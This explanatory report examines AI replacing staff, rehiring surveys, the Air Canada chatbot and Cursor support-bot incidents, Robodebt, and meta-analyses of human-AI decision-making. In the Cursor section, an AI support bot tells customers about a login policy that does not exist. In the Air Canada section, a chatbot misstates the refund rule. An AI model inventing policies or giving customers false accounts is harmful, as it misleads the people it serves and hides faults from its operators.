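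Commonwealth Bank's motive for reversing course is harder to determine because it was under pressure from a union and a tribunal case. The bank conceded that workloads had risen, which suggests the union was right about the facts. Other companies may have made the same mistake with no union to contradict them, and companies whose replacements went smoothly have no reversal to announce. News reports therefore can't show how often replacing staff fails.

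### Are companies rehiring the people they replaced?

Surveys might give a better idea of how common reversals are, but the published percentages refer to different groups, and some are forecasts rather than survey results. Robert Half, a recruitment company, and Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, each produced a survey. The other figures come from Gartner, a research firm that advises managers. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* reports the Robert Half survey, and Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* covers that survey and Orgvue's. National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* gives the sample for Gartner's October 2025 survey.

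| Source | Who answered | Result | Share of which group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, in HRD | 1,365 hiring managers in Canada | 34% have reinstated the jobs or very similar ones | Employers that cut jobs during early AI adoption |
| Orgvue, 2025, in Canadian HR Reporter | Over 1,000 senior business leaders in several countries | 55% say the cuts were wrong | The 39% of leaders who had cut jobs because of AI |
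| Gartner, October 2025, in National Technology News | 321 customer service leaders | 20% have reduced staff because of AI | All leaders surveyed |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Nobody, as this is a forecast | 50% will abandon their plans by 2027 | Organisations that expected to cut customer service staff significantly |
| Gartner, February 2026 | Nobody, as this is a forecast | 50% will rehire for similar work by 2027 | Companies that attributed job cuts to AI |

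These figures do not show that a third or a half of all companies are rehiring. If Gartner's February forecast came true among the 20% of service leaders who had cut staff, about one department in ten would rehire. Orgvue's result equals about 21% of all the leaders it surveyed (0.39 × 0.55), and it measures regret, which does not always lead managers to reverse a decision.

A similar figure for the United States is less reliable. Robert Half writes that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions after implementing AI. Rework, a software company, cites Robert Half for a different claim, that about 29% of companies that cut roles after adopting AI have rehired for some of them. The two numbers are nearly the same but describe different groups, so one may be a misreported version of the other. The Canadian figure is safer to quote, though Robert Half has an interest in the conclusion because it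 earns money when companies hire.

Rehiring does not always mean that the AI failed. In the Canadian survey, 38% of respondents said they had reinstated positions because AI needed more human oversight and quality control than expected, but the same share cited growing demand for their business (respondents could evidently give several reasons). Kathy Ross, an analyst at Gartner, said in the February release that economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts. A company that lays people off in a downturn and blames AI may hire again when sales recover, even if the AI worked as planned.

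Gartner's forecast also covers people hired under different job titles, so a company that dismisses chat workers and then recruits staff to supervise its AI might count as rehiring, even though the work has changed considerably. In Gartner's October 2025 survey, 42% of organisations were hiring for specialised roles such as AI strategists and designers of automated conversations, which former call centre workers won't necessarily get.

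Many customer service departments are still shrinking. In April 2026 Gartner reported that 31% of service leaders had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff by early 2027, and that 63% were reducing staff gradually by not replacing people who left. The leaders were also giving the remaining workers more valuable tasks, somewhat like Ikea. Gradual reductions attract less attention than layoffs and leave no dismissed staff to rehire.

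### What customers say about wanting a person

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 private and business customers in February and March 2026. Of these, 87% said that companies using generative AI for customer service must offer a way to reach a human, and 50% said that generative AI made their dealings with companies easier. At least 37% held both views, since the two shares add up to 137%.

A customer may be happy for AI to tell her when a parcel will arrive and still want a person if it doesn't arrive. The survey question was about having the option of speaking to a person, which respondents could favour without giving anything up. The results do not show how often they would use that option, or how satisfied customers were after speaking to an AI or a person.

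People may choose differently when AI offers them a benefit, such as an earlier appointment. For example, most of the Philippine job applicants who chose an interviewer picked the AI. They were not customers with a complaint, but their choices show why a general wish for human contact poorly predicts what people will do.

Bad experiences seem to make customers much warier. In September 2026 Gartner reported that only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. It advised companies to start with problems the chatbot reliably solves, and to pass any other case to a person along with the information the customer has already given. The advice is sensible, but the 27% figure reflects what customers expect to do. A Klarna customer who says they will never use the chatbot again may well use it the next time a payment goes wrong, if it answers at once and a person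 would take an hour.

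## Air Canada, Cursor and Robodebt: automated answers and decisions without a human check

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank revealed little about what their AI told individual customers. The records are much better for Air Canada, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, and an Australian government scheme known as Robodebt. Each let software answer people or demand money from them without an employee checking first, and some of the results were badly wrong. Human involvement was not a reliable remedy, because employees at Air Canada and in the Australian government handled some of these cases and often failed to put them right.

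### Air Canada's chatbot and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could get the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website, which said that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

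Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return flight five days later. An employee said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon but not the refund.

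Moffatt won in February 2024. The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, carelessly gave misleading information, and caused a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which he found "remarkable". This was his own description of the argument, which, as he reports it, would also have covered the airline's human staff.

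Air Canada also said Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

### Would a clerk have given the right answer?

A clerk could have made the same mistake about the fare, and the airline would probably have been just as liable. Moffatt spoke to an employee on the day of the first booking, but there is no evidence that they discussed when to apply. Moffatt had little reason to ask, because the chatbot seemed to have answered the question. The chatbot's mistake was easier to prove than a clerk's would have been, because Moffatt had a screenshot.

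However, a chatbot can repeat one mistake to every customer who asks. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, but the conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the reply may well have been written in advance. If so, one person comparing it with the linked page could have found the contradiction before any customer saw it, and no one would have needed to monitor the chats. If a language model composed the reply, the wording could vary between customers, and a single check before launch would offer much less protection.

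The airline also had a chance to correct the mistake afterwards, when an employee saw the screenshot in February 2023. The employee understood what had gone wrong, but either could not approve a refund or decided against it. Moffatt had applied the day before the return flight, so the rule against requests after travel may not have excluded that ticket. A reviewer with the authority to pay could have ended the dispute a year earlier for less than the tribunal ordered.

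People make mistakes even when they have time to be careful. By the ruling's figures, the two tickets cost $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36. He also calculated that the outbound flight would have cost $474.23 at the bereavement fare, but the amounts he listed add up to $464.23. Both errors reduced Moffatt's damages, which should have been $20 higher, at $670.88.

### The login policy that Cursor's support bot invented

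Cursor is an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere. In April 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*, users reported that Cursor was unexpectedly logging them out. Fortune reports that this happened when they switched between devices. Customers who contacted support received an email from "Sam", an AI bot, which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy that it had made up.

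The story spread quickly on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised on Reddit. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he wrote that customers could use Cursor on several machines and that the answer came from "a front-line AI support bot". He said the company was investigating whether a recent change to its login security had caused the logouts.

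It had, according to eWeek. Particle.news reports that the company traced the fault to a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in a particular order, and that it affected people on slow connections. It also reports that the company fixed the bug, announced refunds for affected users and began labelling AI-written support replies. The number of customers who left is unclear. Fortune mentions reports of cancellations, while eWeek says some users threatened to cancel.

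The false answer could also have delayed the repair, because it gave customers a reason to stop asking about the logouts. Their complaints were useful bug reports, and a support worker who received several in one day might have asked an engineer about them.

A worker writing her own reply would be unlikely to announce a policy that nobody had told her about, but she might have approved the bot's version if it had reached her as a draft. The company had changed its login security, so a new login rule would have sounded plausible, and she would have had to look for the policy to discover that it did not exist. In the Taobao trial of a drafting assistant, workers used about a fifth of the suggestions that did not fit the customer's problem, which gives some reason to doubt that she would have caught the error.

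Supervision like that of Taobao's AI agent, which transferred a chat when the customer became frustrated or asked for something beyond the AI's abilities, might not have worked either. A question about logging in is routine, and the customer's anger came only after the answer. The company could have done more by requiring the bot to quote a policy from an approved list and to pass the case to a person if it found none. Labelling AI replies warns customers to be careful but does not make the replies more accurate.

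### How Robodebt created debts from averages

Robodebt was rule-based automation, not AI. It compared two sets of records and followed fixed instructions, without learning anything from data. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Raymond Sun, a lawyer, making the same point.

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through a programme called Centrelink, ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only the total each employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year.

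The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The system then invited them to explain any difference. If they could not show that they had reported correctly, the department demanded repayment.

This could create a false debt for, say, a woman who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, and recipients can earn $100 without penalty but lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. (The real rules were more complicated.) She claims only while she is out of work and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer has told the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year, without giving the exact dates. The system therefore divides $26,000 by 26 and counts $1,000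 as her earnings in every fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings assumed by the system | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | Not claimed | $50 |
| False overpayment | $0 | $450 |

At $1,000 a fortnight, she would lose (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = $450 of her benefit. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to $5,850. The scheme often added a 10% penalty, which would bring it to $6,435. She would have to repay nearly all of the $6,500 she received, although she was entitled to all of it.

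If the employer had given the correct dates, the system would have spread the $26,000 over the first 13 fortnights only, and there would have been no debt. But correct dates would not protect someone with irregular shifts. A man who earns $2,000 one fortnight and nothing the next is entitled to $500 in the second fortnight. Averaging would allow him $50 in each, creating a false debt of $400 every four weeks. Averaging could also understate a real debt, for instance by spreading a small amount of unreported income over so many fortnights that the amount in each fell below the limit.

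Richard Glenn, then Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated complaints about the scheme. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes the case of Ms H, who left a job in November 2010 and then claimed unemployment benefit. The system averaged her pay over the whole financial year and produced a debt of $5,874.53. Mr S, a security guard, said he had claimed only when he had no work. He confirmed his annual earnings online because the total was correct, not knowing that the system would average it, and received a debt of $3,777.43. The department eventually reduced both debts to zero.

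### The checks that the department removed

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years. Glenn reports that this turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated the 20,000 that looked most serious. A compliance officer asked the recipient for payslips. If these did not resolve the discrepancy, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Departmental guidelines allowed officers to average someone's earnings only after trying every other way to find the actual amounts.

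Under Robodebt, officers stopped asking employers for records, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. The department also stopped deciding case by case whether someone deserved the 10% penalty. Until early 2017, the system added it automatically if the person did not respond or said no personal difficulties had affected their reporting.

In 2022 the Australian government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, into the scheme. According to its overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online. Some of the debts were more than five years old, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Many recipients had moved house and never saw the letters.

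The department's 2015 pilot had shown that this would be a common problem. Only 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office figures, so averaging would apply to about 80% of cases (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50). By late January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging, a method officers had previously used as a last resort.

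Glenn found that about 20% of the people the department contacted turned out to owe nothing after they explained the discrepancy. He objected to critics who called this an error rate, because the old manual process had produced a similar figure. But the figure covers only people who gave an explanation, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of debts charged to people who never replied. The department had not estimated how many of its debts were too high or too low.

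### How the department treated warnings

Some staff saw the problem early. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014, when the scheme was still a proposal (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors in 2016 that the debts were inaccurate (Department of Social Services, *Robodebt hero awarded King's Birthday honour*).

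In January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, emailed staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote back that Campbell was being "misled", The Canberra Times reports. Senior officials met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change, and the scheme continued for more than two years after she left.

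*Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports that another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing the Australian government over her treatment. Blake alleges that when she objected to averaging in 2016, her team leader told her she could do the work, ask for a transfer or leave the public service.

In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, also warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to the Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way the department assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official in the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the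 proposal.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office, whose investigation should have been an independent check. Glenn concluded in April 2017 that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. Ministers and officials then cited his conclusion as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

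Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, which ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Other recipients could not easily use the decisions because the tribunal did not publish them. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that averaging was unlawful, but the advice remained a draft and nobody acted on it.

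Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, then said that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone.

### What Robodebt cost

The Royal Commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". The Canberra Times reports that one witness, Kathleen Madgwick, had lost her 22-year-old son Jarrad to suicide in 2019 after he found out that the department was demanding money from him. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years (all amounts are in Australian dollars). It has since agreed to large repayments and two settlements. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes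 the first, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* describes the second.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Refunds to about 381,000 people, announced in 2020 | $746 million |
| Debts cancelled | $1,751 million |
| First settlement, approved in June 2021, including legal costs | $112 million |
| Second settlement, approved on 23 June 2026 | $475 million |
| Legal costs of the second settlement | $13.5 million |
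| Running the second settlement | Up to $60 million |

The cancelled debts may include those the government refunded, so adding the first two amounts together could count some debts twice. The refunds only returned money the government had taken. The two settlements and their costs come to as much as $660 million on top of the refunds. Recipients who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments based on individual assessments should start in mid-2028.

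### Would human reviewers have stopped Robodebt?

Sun summarises the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is partly right. An officer following the old procedure would have had a good chance of preventing Ms H's debt, because the department's files showed that it had contacted her employer in December 2010 and confirmed she had left.

But in its first year, Robodebt did have people in the loop. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, the department selected 100,000 cases for staff to process by hand. They sent similar letters, did not contact employers, and averaged the income of anyone who failed to reply or gave incomplete information. The software later used the same unlawful method. Having a person approve each automated debt would have been a nominal review and achieved little if she had to accept the average.

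A person who can look at the evidence can still make the wrong decision. When Ms H first asked for a reassessment, she supplied bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer nevertheless decided she had worked all year, and a debt collector then demanded the full amount. Another officer told her that nothing could be done without payslips and a certificate from her old employer. The department cancelled the debt in January 2017, more than two months after she sent her evidence.

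Human contact might also have revealed who was in distress. Madgwick told the Royal Commission that an automatic system will miss a person's vulnerability if nothing on their file shows it. But staff could miss it too. A woman Glenn calls Ms C said she had cried and screamed during calls to Centrelink. An officer referred her to a social worker only after noticing an email in which she had told a minister she was having suicidal thoughts.

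Manual work would at least have limited the number of people harmed. Officers used to investigate about 20,000 cases a year, while the online system sent 20,000 letters a week. The department planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, about 39 times the old annual number. If it had kept the full manual check, it could have reviewed only a small fraction of these cases unless it hired far more staff, and the promised savings would have shrunk or disappeared.

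The most useful check would have been on the rule itself, before the department applied it to anyone. Lawyers consulted in 2014 said that averaging did not fit a law based on fortnightly earnings, but decision-makers did not act on their advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government genuinely consult frontline staff about new programmes, publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

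Carney, a former member of the tribunal that heard the appeals, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then better protect individual rights but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. Publishing the rules would still make a mistake like this harder to hide. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission, warned about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

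## What 106 experiments show about people deciding with AI

Officers who reviewed Robodebt's false debts sometimes upheld them despite having evidence that they were wrong. A few cases can't show how typical that is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

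### How the researchers combined the experiments

For their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found 5,126. They kept the 74 that described an original experiment in English, measured performance in all three conditions, and gave enough detail to work out how much the participants varied. Many of the experiments tested several versions of the AI or measured several outcomes, so the papers yielded 370 separate comparisons, which statisticians call effect sizes.

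The experiments measured performance in different units, such as accuracy, error or the quality of a text. To put them on one scale, the researchers used a standardised difference called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average of the combination − average of the baseline) / standard deviation among participants

The effect size, *g*, also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. A positive *g* means people with AI did better than the baseline. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means people with AI scored 2.3 points below the baseline. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the same *g* means they scored less than one point below it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

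### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

On average across the 106 experiments, people with AI did better than people alone, which researchers call augmentation. The experiments showed no synergy, which would require the combination to beat both people alone and AI alone.

| People with AI, compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
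| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | +1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

The last row shows that people and AI together typically do better than the weaker of the two alone, but worse than the stronger. A common misreading is that the combination usually does worse than both.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In the 121 comparisons where people did better, adding the AI improved the result by 0.46 over people alone. In the other 249, where the AI did better, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, but better than people alone by 0.74.

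One research team tested both situations with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. Participants asked to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so a firm running such a check would have done better using the AI alone. Participants asked to identify birds in photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, well above what they or the AI scored separately. Malone, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, suggests that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. Both results fit this explanation, although the experiments did not test it directly.

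The kind of task mattered too. When participants chose between options or gave a number, the combination fell short of the better partner by 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text, it came out 0.19 ahead. Only 34 comparisons involved creating something, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work lets the AI fill in routine parts while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers. Writing a reply to a customer is closer to the creative tasks, while approving a refund is closer to the decision tasks.

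Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

Results varied widely around these averages. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. The comparison with the better partner is slightly unfair to the combination. If people and AI are equally good at a task, one will score higher by luck, and the combination has to beat that score. This could matter where the two are close, but it can't explain large losses where the AI was well ahead. The average gain over people alone may be overstated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better partner.

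### When a reviewer improves on the AI

A firm can work out whether its own reviewers help from three numbers, but not from an average of 370 comparisons. The numbers are the share of cases the AI gets right (*a*), the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects (*c*), and the share of the AI's correct answers that she wrongly overturns (*w*).

Before review, the firm has *a* right answers per case. The AI's errors make up a share 1 − *a*, so the reviewer adds (1 − *a*)*c* right answers. She also loses *aw* of those the AI already had. The result is

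accuracy after review = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

Review therefore improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*. Suppose the reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors and overturns just 5% of its right answers. Here is what happens to 1,000 cases:

| | AI is right 90% of the time | AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 900 | 800 |
| Errors she corrects | +40 | +80 |
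| Right answers she overturns | −45 | −40 |
| Right after review | 895 | 840 |

The same careful reviewer improves the results of a mediocre system but slightly worsens those of a good one, because the good one makes few errors for her to correct and gives many right answers that she could wrongly change. She breaks even when the system's accuracy, *a*, equals *c*/(*c* + *w*), or about 89%, where *c* is the share of wrong answers she corrects and *w* is the share of right answers she makes wrong.

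The condition is equivalent to *c*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 99%, she has to be more than 99 times as likely.

The AI was equally accurate in the two tasks above, so the formula shows how differently people used it. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the bird task, participants must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors (0.17/0.27), even if they never overturned a right answer. On the hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least 5% of its right answers, and more if they corrected any errors.

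The formula assumes that each case has one right answer, that the AI's answer stands unless the reviewer changes it, and that a correction counts only if her new answer is right. It treats all mistakes as equally bad and ignores the time she spends reviewing. The table also assumes that *c* and *w* stay the same when the AI improves, which is doubtful because a better AI's remaining errors may be harder to spot. Gérard Cachon, an economist quoted in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, says that workers have less reason to inspect carefully when they expect to find nothing wrong, so firms have to pay more to keep them checking. But reviewers who trust a good system may overturn fewer of its right answers.

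In the same article, Alex Moehring, who has studied how radiologists use AI predictions, suggests automating decisions when the AI is confident and giving people the harder cases. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. It is confident about 800 cases and gets 760 of them right, and it is unsure about the other 200 and gets 140 right. If the reviewer sees only the unsure cases, she corrects 24 errors and changes 7 right answers to wrong ones, so 917 cases are decided correctly. If she reviewed all 1,000, the total would be 895. Moehring's approach works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

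### Why a less accurate result can be better

When some mistakes do far more harm than others, a firm may want a reviewer even if she reduces the number of right answers. Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 calls to a gas company and gets 100 wrong, all of them leaks that it mistakes for harmless smells. The reviewer from the table catches 40 of these leaks but also sends engineers to 45 homes that have no leak. Accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%, but a sensible gas company would accept 45 wasted visits to find 40 leaks.

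More generally, review is worthwhile if

(1 − *a*)*c* × cost of an AI error > *aw* × cost of a reviewer's error + cost of reviewing a case

Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about bail decisions and medical scans, where rare errors can do extreme harm. They write that including people may be worthwhile if it reduces those errors, even when the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. In most of the experiments, every mistake counted equally, so the results don't show how often including people reduces the most harmful ones.

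The argument holds only if the reviewer catches the expensive errors. A reviewer who corrects 40% of all errors may be catching mostly obvious, harmless ones. She also has the least practice recognising rare errors, so a firm can't assume that its overall correction rate applies to them.

### Did participants have a chance to learn?

The participants in most of these experiments were new to the AI they worked with. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) reanalysed all 74 papers to see what participants could have learned. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answer after each case, and without it they could hardly learn when the AI was reliable.

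The human-AI combination scored +0.12 relative to the better partner alone with such feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure clearly differs from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers. The estimate was then +0.30 with feedback, although the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero, and a clearly negative −0.31 without it. Explanations may be useful mainly to people who can check whether a convincing explanation tends to come with a right answer.

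This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have used tasks that suit people better. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, controlling for each of the other factors in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

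In three studies examined case by case, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to learn from. That would reduce the losses from adding a person, but a person who learns to agree with the AI every time can only match it, and has to learn which of its answers to reject in order to do better.

Many jobs offer little feedback of this kind. A recruiter rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done, and a support worker whose customer doesn't write back may never know if her answer was right. So experiments without feedback are more realistic than they first appear. A firm could give reviewers more feedback by having someone establish the right answer in a sample of cases and show them where they and the AI went wrong.

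### Comparisons with newer models

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the original experiments predate the leading language models and that most of the AI in them sorted cases into categories. In some experiments, the "AI" was a set of answers the researchers had prepared in advance.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. From 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first set, they obtained 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people alone. People with AI did better by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

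The pattern has therefore held despite a change in technology. The size of the loss is less certain, since it shrinks to 0.20 when eight experiments with unusual results are excluded. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, although a second AI system checked further samples and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

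Dividing a job between people and AI was associated with better results in the update, but it helps only if each part goes to whichever does it better. The first meta-analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work. In one, the AI classified the images where it was predicted to be more reliable than a person and left the rest to a person. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people wrote alone.

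Two further studies from 2026 tested recent models on questions that require judgement, such as checking facts or detecting deception. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority answer of several people was right on 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them, based on how confident each was, was right on 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is too small to distinguish from chance in this study.

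Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's top two answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the AI's right answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

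Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. They picked tasks that both people and AI often get wrong, so the scores don't show how good the models are in general. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time, and groups of three people who had not seen its answers were right 62.5% of the time. The groups were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, and Sonnet was right where the groups were wrong on 15.5%.

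Other people saw up to three of the AI's suggested answers, in random order and with short reasons. The reported results can be converted into *c* and *w*:

| | People without AI | People with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the AI alone was wrong (*c*) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Wrong where the AI alone was right (*w*) | 23.7% | 16.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |

People with suggestions corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so a firm that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed. In one deception test, the AI sometimes ranked a wrong answer first and the right one lower. In those cases, people who picked one of its suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see the ranking.

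People did somewhat better with a second method, in which Google's Gemini broke each question into parts and filled in most of the answers. They were right 64.5% of the time, about one percentage point more than Gemini alone. They again corrected fewer of the AI's errors than people working without the assistance. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the differences.

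Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the people would have scored 78%. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between them, mostly based on confidence, but even the best averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. The AI was too often confident and wrong on these questions, although sending uncertain cases to a person is sensible in principle.

Participants in both studies were paid online workers without special expertise, and experts may do better. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They flagged 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and 10% of the correct assessments. If the experts had replaced every assessment they flagged, and had always corrected the planted errors among them, they would have raised the accuracy of any AI that was right less than about 81% of the time.

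AI also continues to improve the work of people who would otherwise work alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps court staff check claims that a defendant has not answered. It found that reviewers with the tool were 5.3 points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. A court that must have a person check each case can use this kind of augmentation even if the AI would have done better alone.

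### What laboratory tasks leave out

A worker often knows things that the AI doesn't. She can phone a seller, remember a similar complaint from last week or ask a colleague, while a participant in an experiment on judging hotel reviews has only the text. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of how far people rely on AI, found that about a third of the studies simulated the AI. According to the review, experiments with online workers doing unfamiliar tasks with little at stake may not represent real decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments they analysed may not represent workplaces, and that they had to leave out tasks that either people or AI can't do alone.

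Some experiments may also have judged participants unfairly. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) point out that taking an umbrella because of a bad forecast is reasonable even if it stays dry. They examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in how people decide with AI, and only 10 had given participants enough information to identify the best choice. This weakens claims that people reason badly, but it doesn't change the accuracy figures, because a wrong decision is still wrong even if the person had no way of knowing better.

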